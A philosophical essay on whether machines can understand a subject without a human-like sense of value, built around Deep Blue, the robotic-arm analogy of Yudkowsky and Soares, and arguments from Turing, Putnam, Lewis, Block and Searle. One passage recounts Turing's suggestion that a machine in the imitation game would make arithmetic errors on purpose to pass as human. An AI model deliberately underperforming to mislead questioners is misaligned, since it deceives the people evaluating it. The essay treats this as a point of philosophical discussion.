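# Can a machine understand a subject without a human-like sense of value? The analogy of the robotic arm without blood

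## Deep Blue and the robotic arm without blood: the question and its terms

Deep Blue was a supercomputer IBM designed to play chess. In May 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, in a six-game match in New York. It did not have his feel for a position or care whether it won. People have drawn opposite lessons from that result. Some conclude that a machine can master a subject, and perhaps understand it, without anything like the human sense of what is good or important in it. Others conclude that a machine can win at chess without understanding it, as they think Deep Blue did.

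Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the first reading most compactly. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and in 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a supplement on the book's website, discusses Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue. They write there that supposing Deep Blue must play defective chess because it lacks parts that a human player has is "like expecting a robotic arm containing no blood to fail" just as a human arm would if someone drained it. *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, another page on the site, returns to the image, noting that robot arms work without soft skin or red blood and that airplanes fly without flapping their wings.

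Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the supplement to warn against two habits of thought about AI: anthropomorphism, the assumption that a mind which works must be humanlike, and what they call mechanomorphism, the assumption that a mind which isn't humanlike can't work. Mechanomorphism often takes the form of "mechanoskepticism", their word for the strong intuition that no mere machine could do what a human does. Kasparov is their main example of it. They care about the point mainly because they fear that a superintelligent AI will know perfectly well what people want and be indifferent to it. That fear makes sense only if a mind can know about values without sharing them.

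### Kasparov's prediction and the two matches

In a 1989 interview in the French magazine *Jeux & Stratégie*, Thierry Paunin asked Kasparov whether a computer would one day be world champion. Two top grandmasters, Portisch and Larsen, had already lost to machines, but Kasparov called the idea ridiculous. "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" he said, in the translation given in *Garry Kasparov*, a page on Edward Winter's chess history site. He added that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, by which he also meant intuition and imagination.

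Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. The computer won the opening game, the first time a machine had beaten a reigning champion under normal tournament conditions. Kasparov then won three games and drew two to take the match 4–2.

One move from the game he lost stayed with Kasparov. Deep Blue had pushed a pawn to a square where he could simply take it. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* (1996), an essay for *Time*, he wrote that he could see no forced way for White to win the pawn back, but he sensed that Black's loose pawns and somewhat exposed king would probably repay White with a better position. He might have played the move himself. He had thought computers never would, because they judge positions mainly by counting material and cannot work out what a damaged pawn structure will mean twenty moves later. "I could feel–I could smell–a new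 kind of intelligence across the table," he wrote.

Yudkowsky and Soares quote this passage but leave out its sequel. Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue had calculated the possible continuations up to the point where it won the pawn back, six moves later, so for the machine the move was not a sacrifice. He asked whether a move counts as intelligent when the computer makes it "for completely different reasons", and whether the intelligence of an action depends on who or what performs it. He called this a philosophical question that he had no time to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy is meant to settle that question. The sequel also helps their case, since it is a clear example of calculation leading to the same move that instinct had suggested.

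The discovery reassured him. For the rest of the match he tried to avoid giving the computer anything concrete to calculate towards, and he reported that it then drifted without a plan. At that stage, Deep Blue lost games because of what it lacked.

Kasparov prepared for the rematch of May 1997 on the same principle. He wrote in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch* (1997) that the approach worked perfectly in the first game and never again. In the second game, an improved Deep Blue passed up a large short-term advantage for a sounder position, and Kasparov credited it with "a very human sense of danger". He resigned that game, but a spectator on the internet soon pointed out that he could have forced a draw. After three draws, he lost the sixth game in 19 moves and the match 3½–2½.

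Kasparov remained world champion after losing his match to Deep Blue, although Yudkowsky and Soares write at one point that he "lost the world championship to Deep Blue". Christopher Chabris explained in *Brave New Chess World* (1997), the same month as the match, that the title Kasparov had held since 1985 was not at stake in New York. Yudkowsky and Soares get this right elsewhere in the supplement, and the error doesn't affect their argument.

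### The missing gear

The words "logical" and "inspired" describe how chess moves strike people. A queen sacrifice that gains nothing is a bad move, and the sacrifices that people admire tend to be the ones that win. A program that searches for winning moves will therefore find many of the admired ones, without distinguishing inspired moves from logical ones. The examples of Deep Blue and the robotic arm are meant to correct a mistaken picture of the machine as a human player with some parts removed, who would keep the moves that feel logical and lose the ones that feel inspired. Television has often drawn machines and logical minds this way. In a 1966 episode of *Star Trek*, the logical Mr. Spock loses to Captain Kirk at three-dimensional chess and complains that Kirk's play is illogical.

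A human arm fails without blood because its muscles need what the blood carries. A robotic arm runs on motors and a power supply, so it doesn't need blood. Similarly, a human player who lost some faculty would play worse because the rest of his thinking depends on it, but it doesn't follow that a system built without that faculty lacks something it needs.

The supplement names two quite different gears that Deep Blue lacked. The first is an intuitive sense of how good a position is. Deep Blue had only a fairly simple evaluator and drew most of its strength from looking ahead. Chabris says it examined 200 million positions a second (Yudkowsky and Soares say two billion, which is probably a mistake). The second is passion for the game. Deep Blue did not enjoy chess or want to prove itself the best. As Yudkowsky and Soares say, suddenly losing those motives would cripple a rising human player,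 but Deep Blue was not crippled by lacking them.

Deep Blue replaced a human player's evaluation of positions with a cruder one, backed by an enormous amount of search. It had no feeling to take the place of passion, only a program whose every operation served to win the game. Someone could accept the argument about passion and still doubt the argument about evaluation, or the reverse. The phrase "a sense of value" obscures this difference because it covers both, as well as a third thing.

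### Three things a sense of value can be

*Evaluation* is ranking the states of a domain as better or worse for some goal. Kasparov was evaluating when he looked at the loose Black pawns and judged that White stood better. Experts in 1996 thought this ability would save him. According to NPR's *A supercomputer beat a human chess champ 30 years ago* (2026), the grandmaster Michael Rohde said at the time that the machine could see all the possibilities but found it very hard to tell whether one position was slightly better than another. Rohde was describing a weakness in the machine's evaluation, not a lack of it. Any program that chooses between positions has to rank them somehow, so Deep Blue had a sense of value in this first meaning.

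*Motivation* is what drives a system to pursue the goal, and in people it works largely through feeling. "I like to win the game. I love it, yes, I need it," Kasparov told *Playboy* in 1989, in an interview that Winter collects. When he resigned the last game in 1997, he said, "I lost my fighting spirit" (Bruce Weber, *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*, 1997). That remark is limited evidence, because Chabris reports that Kasparov had also muddled the order of his opening moves, which would have caused him trouble against a strong opponent in any mood. Still, Deep Blue had no fighting spirit to lose. After his first loss in 1996, Kasparov said that the machine had beaten him so badly partly because it had no doubts and was not scared by illusory threats. A player can lose in an afternoon the feelings that sustained him through years of study, whereas a machine without those feelings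 gets neither their benefit nor the harm of losing them.

*Appreciation* is grasping why something in a domain matters or is good. Kasparov called the pawn push "wonderful". He saw it as a sacrifice, a real loss that White accepts for a less tangible gain, and he could explain what that gain was. Deep Blue calculated that White would win the pawn back. Kasparov's judgment and Deep Blue's calculation favoured the same move, presumably as the best available, but only Kasparov appreciated what was good about it.

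The three do not always occur together. A beginner who reads a chess program's score off a screen can correctly say which side is ahead without knowing why. A retired master watching the same game may see exactly why and not care who wins. Many players badly want to win but cannot tell a good position from a bad one. So the question of whether a machine needs a human-like sense of value to understand a subject is three questions, which may have different answers.

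### Understanding and performance

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Deep Blue played chess at Kasparov's level using a different kind of cognition. This is a claim about performance, and the match results support it. Whether Deep Blue understood chess is a separate question.

Philosophers usually take understanding to be a grasp of how the things in a domain are connected. A person can know that it is raining and know almost nothing else about rain, but nobody can understand the American Civil War by knowing one isolated fact about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) includes Jonathan Kvanvig's definition of understanding as a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual connections among the pieces of information in a subject. Robert Nozick added that understanding a thing involves placing it in a network of possibilities and seeing what would have happened had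 something been different. This is why the usual signs of understanding are explaining, predicting and coping with new cases, whereas performance alone may consist only of correct outputs on familiar ones.

Kasparov described a 1996 game in which he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. Until then, Deep Blue's opening play would have looked as well informed as any grandmaster's. But it could not match the new position to the similar ones in its database, so it had to start calculating and found no good plan. Kasparov wrote that a human would have wondered what he was up to, judged the change meaningless and moved on.

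Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, has argued that the feeling of having understood is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theorists, who often have this feeling in abundance, make it easy to believe that it isn't sufficient. If de Regt is right, the absence of an "aha" in Deep Blue doesn't show whether it understands chess. But setting the feeling aside doesn't explain what grasping a subject consists in. Stephen Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, complained that writers on understanding mostly leave this to the imagination, and the disagreement about machines is largely about this question.

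### The same job, or the same job done the same way

Two systems are *functionally equivalent* when they do the same job, whatever goes on inside them. *Mechanism-matching* is stricter, requiring a system to do the job by the same kind of inner process as a human. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a similar distinction between weak and strong equivalence, which Stevan Harnad explains in *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a University of Southampton discussion thread. Weakly equivalent systems need only match in their inputs and outputs, while strongly equivalent systems must also run the same program step by step, though their hardware may differ.

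By that standard Deep Blue and Kasparov were not even weakly equivalent, since they would often have chosen different moves from the same position. They did the same job only in the looser sense that both won games against the strongest opponents. Playing chess is also a narrow job, and it belongs at the lowest level of the scale of machine tests in Harnad's *Minds, Machines and Turing*. The scale starts with "toy" fragments of human ability and rises through everything a pen pal could do, then everything a body could do, to a match in internal workings.

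Pylyshyn's distinction also exposes a weakness in the arm analogy. Blood is hardware, whereas an intuitive sense of a position's value looks more like part of the program. Someone who insists on strong equivalence could therefore accept that an arm doesn't need blood, yet not concede that a machine can understand chess without such a sense.

Kasparov has leaned both ways. In the 1996 essay he wrote that if computers understood the game they might act differently, which implies that understanding would show in the moves. A few lines later he wondered whether the right move, made for other reasons, was intelligent at all. In 2010 he wrote in *The New York Review of Books* that Deep Blue was "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent". In a 2026 interview published by the Greek broadcaster Skai, he said the latest progress in AI had strengthened his belief that human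 and machine intelligence differ in kind. Chabris had concluded the opposite within weeks of the rematch, arguing that it is irrelevant whether a system produces intelligent behaviour by intuition or by brute force.

A robotic arm that closes on a cup and lifts it has gripped the cup. It would be odd to ask whether the arm really gripped it, or gripped it in the right way, because gripping is just holding something firmly. The dispute over Deep Blue and its successors is about whether understanding works the same way. Explaining, predicting and handling new cases may be enough for understanding. Or understanding may also require something else, such as the right kind of inner process or a stake in how things turn out, which a machine could lack even if it got everything right.

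## The view that the same work can be done by other means

A human arm depends on blood to bring its muscles oxygen and fuel, carry away heat and waste, and deliver what the tissue needs to repair itself. A robotic arm can do without blood because it draws its energy from a cable, sheds heat through its casing and relies on a technician for repairs.

Laid out in steps, the argument in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* runs roughly like this:

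1. A missing part causes failure only in a design that depends on that part.
2. A human arm depends on blood. A robotic arm doesn't, because other things do the jobs it needs done.
3. So the lack of blood is no reason to expect a robotic arm to fail.
4. Kasparov's chess depended on his intuition and his passion. Deep Blue's design depended on neither.
5. So the lack of intuition and passion was no reason to expect Deep Blue to play badly.

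Step 1 is close to a truism, and the argument depends mostly on step 4. Yudkowsky and Soares can be confident that Deep Blue played without passion because it is an older program whose code people understood in detail, and nothing in that code called for a love of chess. It is less clear that the machine could do without intuition. In 1996 it played aimlessly whenever it had nothing concrete to calculate towards, which suggests that it still needed a better sense of position. Betting on Kasparov that year was therefore reasonable. The mistake was to infer that a machine must perform badly because it lacks the human part, and that inference would have been wrong even if Deep Blue had kept losing.

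An invalid argument can have a true conclusion, and Yudkowsky and Soares criticize invalid arguments on their own side too. They think advanced AI is likely to wipe out humanity, but they reject the argument that it will do so by blindly carrying on with some task, because that argument assumes a machine cannot understand what people meant. The analogy also gives no reason for optimism about a particular machine. A robotic arm without blood can still have a bad motor, so finding out whether it will lift the cup requires examining the arm.

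They trace anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism to the same assumption, that any mind that works must work like a human's. Anthropomorphism infers that a working machine mind must be humanlike, while mechanomorphism infers that a machine unlike a human can't have a working mind. A single mind that works in an unhuman way refutes both. Whether Deep Blue is such a case depends on whether winning at chess is enough to count as a working mind.

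Before computers, every strong chess player was human and so had both intuition and blood. Observing these players could not show which of the two strong chess required, so their record is a poor reason to think that it probably needs intuition. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described people who generalize from a similarly limited sample. They have seen thousands of machines, most of them ugly and useless outside one narrow purpose, and they conclude that machines have to be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

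So the inference fails, but it doesn't follow that a machine that does the work understands it. A bird gets both lift and thrust by flapping its wings, whereas an aeroplane gets lift from fixed wings and thrust from an engine. Both fly, because flying is travelling through the air by any means. Swimming and walking are particular ways of moving, so a ferry crosses a lake without swimming and a wheelchair crosses a room without walking. Extending the analogy from arms to understanding therefore requires the further premise that "understand" behaves like "fly" and not like "walk". The supplement doesn't argue for that premise, which philosophers have debated since the first computers.

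### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's examination

Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, rejected this view in a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949. "When we hear it said that wireless valves think," he said, "we may despair of language." (Valves were the glass tubes that early computers used as switches.) He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write sonnets or concertos "because of thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by a chance arrangement of symbols, and know that it had written them. He thought no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes, grief when its valves fused or misery over its mistakes.

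By this standard, two machines could write identical sonnets and only one of them would pass. Jefferson wanted the machine to match the human mechanism, and much of the mechanism he had in mind was motivation, since the poem had to come out of feeling. He continued his criticism in a radio discussion with Turing and others, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952).

Turing's first reply was that, if the demand is taken strictly, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks. People avoid arguing about this by adopting what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he expected Jefferson to extend the convention to a machine rather than accept solipsism.

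His second reply bears more directly on understanding. Examiners use an oral exam, or viva voce, to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing imagined one for a machine that had written a sonnet opening with Shakespeare's comparison to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep giving answers like these.

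The examiner is asking about value, namely why one word is better than another and what would make a comparison flattering, so the viva tests appreciation. Turing's imagined machine shows appreciation in the usual ways, by giving reasons and handling a case it could hardly have prepared for. A teacher would say that a student who answered like that understood the line.

Still, the viva doesn't completely answer Jefferson's objection. Jefferson had asked what caused the sonnet, and good answers about a poem don't reveal whether emotion produced it. Turing answered the question of how anyone could tell, and left open whether there is some fact that the evidence doesn't show. He admitted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think anyone had to solve it before settling what machines could do.

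*Can Machines Think?*, an early philosophical reply to Turing, argues that if a machine repeated "I feel toothache" or "I enjoy strawberries and cream", we would not take the words as we take them from a person, and might suppose that there was a gramophone record inside. Turing had already addressed this possibility, since a recording can't answer a follow-up question. But the paper also argues that even if a parrot argued like a man, we would be reluctant to credit it with conscious thought.

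The toothache case is persuasive, but it differs from the sonnet case. "I feel toothache" is about the speaker, and it is false if the speaker feels nothing. "It wouldn't scan" is about the poem, so its truth doesn't depend on who says it, and a speaker without feelings could give it as the right reason for rejecting the word. Even if machines feel nothing, that doesn't settle whether they could grasp what is good in a sonnet. To show that they couldn't, one would also have to show that grasping it consists partly of feeling.

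Turing also noticed that explaining how a machine might do an admired thing makes little impression, because people assume that the method, being mechanical, must be "really rather base". This closely fits Kasparov, who had doubts about the pawn push once he learned that calculation lay behind it.

*Aren't AIs "just math"?*, another page on the site of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, identifies a fallacy of composition in this sort of reaction. A picture stored as ones and zeros can show flowers in sunlight without looking cold or numerical. Human brains run on chemicals such as norepinephrine, yet people think about much besides chemistry. A whole can have features that its parts lack, so an arithmetical basis doesn't rule out understanding. It doesn't establish understanding either, since a pocket calculator also runs on arithmetic and understands nothing.

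Turing acknowledged that his test is biased against machines that think differently from people. In his imitation game, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A man who tried to pass for a computer would fail at once, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Likewise, a machine might think in a way that is "very different from what a man does" and fail to pass for a man. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it doesn't matter if a machine does pass. He was therefore offering the game as sufficient to show thinking, not as a requirement for it.

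Deep Blue would have failed Turing's imitation game immediately because it could not hold a conversation. The game lets a machine use non-human methods as long as nobody can tell from its answers. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the answer comes after half a minute and is wrong by a hundred. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose.

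### The same state in different materials

The same paper contains an early statement of multiple realizability, the thesis that physically different systems can produce the same kind of state or function. Turing called it a superstition to attach importance to the fact that computers and nervous systems are both electrical. The nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer, the Analytical Engine, that was to work entirely with wheels and cards. Babbage never completed it, and it would have been slow. But any digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any other, so electricity can't be what matters. Turing advised anyone looking for real similarities to look for "mathematical analogies of function".

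One of his examples shows what such an analogy consists of. A wheel clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of its three positions. If the positions are numbered 1, 2 and 3, with the lamp lit in 3, a short table describes the whole machine: with the lever off, 1 leads to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 back to 1, and with the lever on, each position leads to itself. A state counts as position 3 in this description because the lamp is lit and position 1 comes next if the lever is off. Nobody could work out from the table that the machine contains a wheel. Three electrical switches could also fit the table, and so could three people in a ring passing a hat, with a lamp by one of them.

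Functionalism defines mental states in this way, by their role. On this view, a state is pain if injury tends to cause it and it tends to cause wincing, a wish for it to stop and the belief that one is in pain. Any system with a state that plays this role is in pain, whatever the system is made of, just as a valve can be plastic or brass as long as it controls the flow of a liquid. Functionalism was the most popular theory of its kind in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, with 33% accepting or leaning towards it, against 22% for dualism and 13% for the theory that mental states are brain states. Its best-known critics, John Searle and Ned Block, described imaginary systems that have the organisation functionalism requires but, they argued, no mind.

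Hilary Putnam argued for this view in a 1967 paper that he later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). He opposed the claim that pain is identical to a certain physical and chemical state of the brain. If that claim were true, everything that feels pain would have to be capable of that state, including reptiles and molluscs, whose brains are built quite differently from ours. Those who make this claim about pain also make it about every other psychological state, so a single counterexample would refute their theory. For example, a mammal and an octopus might both be hungry even though the chemistry behind their hunger differs. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that such a case exists, but he had no measurements to support this.

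The examples of octopuses and Babbage's wheels address only part of the worry about the robotic arm. They show that the material can change while the organisation stays the same, but Deep Blue differed from Kasparov in organisation as well. Putnam later extended his argument to cover such differences. In 1988 he rejected his own functionalism because he thought that different programs, as well as different materials, can probably realize the same mental state. If he was right, a mental state cannot be identical to any single program, which counts against the theory that a mind is a particular program. His argument also supports the analogy, because it implies that a machine could reach a human mental state in a way that no human brain does.

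David Lewis tried to keep what was right in both theories. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980) he imagined a Martian who reacts to injury just as we do and tries just as hard to avoid it, but who has a hydraulic mind. When someone pinches him, small cavities in his feet inflate, and nothing like a human nerve fires. Lewis judged that the Martian is in pain. His second character is a human madman whose brain enters the usual human pain state. That state turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he feels no inclination to stop it, but Lewis judged that he is in pain too.

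Lewis said that pain is whichever physical state normally plays the pain role in a creature's own kind. In humans that is a brain state, and in Martians it is the inflation of their feet. In *Reduction of Mind* he calls himself a reductive materialist and says that mental states are identical to physical ones, but only contingently, because a different state might have played the same role.

The Martian, who has hydraulics where a human has nerves, is the mental counterpart of the robotic arm. The madman's pain, on this proposal, counts as pain because of what the same state does in other people, but if a machine is the only one of its kind, it isn't obvious which others to compare it with. The proposal also implies that whether a creature is in pain could depend on how many creatures of various sorts exist, which is hard to believe.

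Many readers will feel that this account leaves out how pain feels. Lewis replied, on his paper's last page and in a postscript he added in 1983, that how pain feels was his subject all along. Pain is a feeling, he argued, so a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how that state feels. An objector may respond that nobody who hasn't tasted Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, knows what it is like, however much science they learn, so the theory seems to miss a kind of information. Lewis held that people who taste Vegemite gain abilities rather than information. They can recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict by imagining it whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

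He illustrated this with a device that has two parts. One stores facts and reasons with them. The other makes a template of any pattern it is exposed to and uses it to recognise the pattern later. The device might hold a full description of a pattern it has never been exposed to and still be unable to recognise it, because nothing in it turns descriptions into templates. It would have the facts but lack an ability or, as Lewis also put it, lack the information in usable form.

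If understanding a subject involves coping with new cases, then lacking an ability could damage that understanding. A critic who knows everything about a piece of music except how it sounds might predict badly which changes would ruin it. But the critic lacks an ability, and another way of reaching the same predictions would make up for that. On Lewis's account, then, a machine that has never felt anything about chess or music is worse off only where its lack of feeling leaves it unable to do something.

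### Running blades and robot blood

Unlike pain in Martians, artificial limbs can be measured. Oscar Pistorius, a South African sprinter, lost both legs below the knee as an infant and raced on curved carbon-fibre blades. The blades have no muscle or blood, but they bend under the runner's weight and spring back. The international athletics federation barred him from its competitions, arguing that the blades gave him an advantage. In 2008 the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the ban because the federation had not proved an overall advantage.

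Peter Weyand and colleagues tested him and published their results in 2009 as *The Fastest Runner on Artificial Legs*. He used energy at a similar rate to runners with natural legs and tired over a sprint in much the same way, but his stride was different. At top speed his feet stayed on the ground longer than theirs, he pushed against it less hard, and he brought his legs forward more quickly.

The researchers then disagreed about what the results meant, though they had made most of the disputed measurements together. Weyand and Matthew Bundle argued that the light blades gave him a large advantage by letting him swing his legs so fast. Several of their former co-authors, including Rodger Kram and Hugh Herr, replied that the evidence did not show this. Whether a blade does "the same job" as a lower leg depended on whether one looked at energy use, fatigue, force or race time.

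This complicates the analogy but doesn't refute it. He could run on the blades, and it would have been foolish to predict that he couldn't because he had no calf muscles. But the blades' functional equivalence to legs was a matter of degree, and it held on some measures but not others. Similarly, Deep Blue matched Kasparov in results while choosing different moves. Anyone who says that a machine does what a human does when she understands a subject should be ready to specify which of those things it does, and how closely.

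Since the analogy was made, researchers have built a robot with a circulating liquid that journalists called robot blood. *Electrolytic Vascular Systems for Energy-Dense Robots*, published in *Nature* in 2019 by Cameron Aubin and colleagues, describes the robot, which swims and is modelled on a lionfish. The liquid is part of a battery, so it stores the energy that the robot runs on, and the pumps also use its pressure to move the fins.

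The fluid is blood only in the loosest sense, since it has no cells and carries no oxygen, but it does one of blood's jobs, which is to distribute stored energy around a moving body. The engineers used one liquid for both energy storage and hydraulics because it saved some of the weight of a separate battery. A machine can lack a human part and still face the problem that the part solved, and if the problem is pressing enough, something else will have to solve it. Deep Blue, for example, lacked Kasparov's feel for a position but still needed an evaluation function to rank positions.

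### Whether multiple realization is as common as its defenders say

Putnam's octopus persuaded many philosophers, but others have since argued that real cases are rarer than he supposed. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale pointed out that neuroscientists map the human brain partly by studying other animals, and expect a region that handles vision in a monkey to have a counterpart in people. This practice should have failed if psychological functions were independent of brain structure, but it has succeeded. Bechtel and Mundale also suspected that the octopus argument is persuasive because it uses uneven standards. Philosophers describe hunger so loosely that people and octopuses share it, but describe brains in such detail that they differ. Hunger might also differ between people and octopuses if it were described in as much detail.

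Lawrence Shapiro asked what it takes for two realizations to count as different. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull corks in the same way, so the difference in metal does not make them different realizations. A spring mousetrap and a glue mousetrap are better candidates, since they catch mice by different processes. But Shapiro argued that these traps may have so little in common that we can learn nothing about mousetraps in general except that they catch mice. Thomas Polger, who later worked with Shapiro, also held that many supposed cases of multiple realization involve only differences like the one between the corkscrews.

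Functionalists can reply that their claim is about what could realize a mental state, so one genuine example would establish it. They can also question the evidence from brains. Humans and monkeys have similar visual areas because they inherited them from a common ancestor. This doesn't show that vision requires that arrangement, any more than the fact that all mammals have blood shows that lifting requires blood. A fairer test would compare lineages that evolved the same ability separately, as birds and bats did with flight. If unrelated creatures repeatedly evolved the same inner mechanism, that would be evidence that few others are available.

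Deep Blue satisfies even Shapiro's strict standard. Its search is a different process from recognising a weak pawn structure at sight, so it and Kasparov differed as the mousetraps do and not as the corkscrews do. Shapiro's worry about triviality then applies to them. Such different systems could both fit the description "wins at championship chess" because it is coarse. A more detailed description, such as "sees what Kasparov saw in the pawn push and can explain it to a student", fitted Kasparov but not the machine.

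Understanding a whole subject is demanding. The more requirements a description of it includes, the fewer kinds of mechanism are likely to meet them all, and those that remain might all have something like a human sense of value. The argument from the robotic arm can't rule that out. But it does mean that anyone who claims the feeling or the intuition is necessary has to explain what it does and why nothing else could do it.

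## The view that understanding depends on how the work is done

That demand is a problem for critics who think a machine needs some human faculty to do the work. Other critics accept that a machine might one day do everything a person who understands a subject can do. They still doubt that it would understand, because they think understanding depends partly on how the work is done.

Everyday judgments support this view. In the early 1900s a German horse named Clever Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof, and many scientists believed he could do arithmetic. *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a Quanta Magazine interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. He had been reading people's faces, which changed slightly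 when his taps reached the right number. People who know this don't think Hans was doing arithmetic, even when he got the sums right.

But Hans's mistakes showed that he didn't understand, so anyone who judges understanding by performance alone can say that he failed a wider test. To show that the method matters in itself, the critics need a machine that would pass every test and still plainly not understand.

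### Block's table of conversations

The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to defend psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible circumstance while only one of them is intelligent.

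Suppose the test is an hour of typed conversation. Only so many characters fit into an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers with unlimited time write out and store every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When the judge types an opening line, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and sends its second line. After the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and sends the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. To give the machine a steady character, the programmers can ask themselves how one particular person would reply.

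The stored conversations in Block's machine would include Turing's imagined viva on the sonnet, with its remark about Christmas. The machine plays back a prepared answer to each question, including every follow-up. Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster. The good sense in its replies belongs to the programmers, who judged which answers were better or worse before anyone switched it on.

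Nobody could build such a table. If the judge had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, there would be 10^81 possible conversations after 27 turns, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that lasts the hour must therefore work some other way. Deep Blue's opening database was a small table of this kind, and a slight change in the order of moves was enough to make it fail.

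So in practice a long conversation is good evidence of how a machine works inside, but the behavioural test still fails as an account of what intelligence is. If intelligence simply is the capacity to converse sensibly, then every possible machine with that capacity is intelligent, including machines too big for our universe. A defender of this account could require the machine to converse without a table that grows explosively with the length of the conversation. But that is a condition on the inner process, so adding it concedes Block's point that intelligence depends on how the machine produces its replies.

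*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, and that Block was wrong to locate it in the inner process. The difference might show in answers to questions about the present, since a table finished last year has no right answer to "What time is it?" or "What was that noise?" Block's programmers could deal with this by indexing the table to clock and microphone readings as well as to sentences, though this would make the table even larger.

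Block's machine is a problem for behaviourism, but functionalists can agree with him about it. The roles they care about link mental states to one another, and the machine's table has hardly any such links. Corrupting one entry makes only one reply wrong, whereas a person who came to believe that winters are warm would answer hundreds of questions differently.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued for the much stronger view that no program, however organised, could be enough for understanding. He had in mind programs of the 1970s that answered questions about simple stories, and the claim that they literally understood those stories. He imagined himself in a room with English instructions for handling Chinese characters, which mean nothing to him. People outside pass in a story and some questions about it, all in Chinese. He follows the instructions,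 matching characters by their shapes, and passes out answers that read like a fluent speaker's. Searle does everything the computer does but understands nothing of the story, so he concluded that running the program cannot be what produces understanding.

Searle argued that running a program does not give a computer intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. He held that causal features of the brain produce intentionality in people, and that any other mechanism would need causal powers equal to the brain's to produce it. He did not say that only neurons could have those powers. He regarded people as machines that think and left open that other machines might think too, but denied that running a program could be what made them think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that his target was functionalism, especially the version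 that treats minds as information-processing systems.

The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, instructions and notes understands Chinese. Searle thought it ridiculous that a man who doesn't understand Chinese could form a system that does by combining with bits of paper. He also argued that if he memorised the instructions and did all the work in his head, he still wouldn't understand Chinese, even though "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*). He added that a stomach can be described as processing information, so the reply would imply that minds are everywhere.

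The point about stomachs is weak, because functionalists require a particular organisation, not just any information processing. The argument that the man could memorise the instructions and still not understand Chinese is also inconclusive, because he might be running a process that does understand it. A laptop can emulate a home computer from the 1980s, and the emulated computer can crash while the laptop keeps running, even though everything in the emulated computer is in the laptop. The systems reply shows only that the process might understand Chinese when the man doesn't. Its defenders' one reason for thinking that the room does understand is the quality of the answers, and the two sides disagree about whether that is a good enough reason.

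Searle in his room lacks abilities as well as the feeling of understanding. He can't say in English what the story was about, or pick out a hamburger when the Chinese word for one comes up. A functionalist would agree that a man in that position doesn't understand.

The room as a whole can't pick out a hamburger either, since only paper passes through the door. According to the robot reply, this is the real defect, and putting the program in a robot with a camera and limbs would fix it by causally connecting the symbols to the things they stand for. Searle answered that, without his knowing it, some of the characters he receives might come from a camera and some that he sends out might drive motors. He would still be following instructions and wouldn't know what any character meant. He also pointed out that his opponents had conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough by itself.

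Many people who believe in machine understanding readily concede that. Harnad, whose scale of machine tests appeared earlier, compared a system without such connections to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Searle's answer to the robot reply depends on the same inference as his answer to the systems reply. He concludes that the whole robot fails to know something because the man inside fails to know it.

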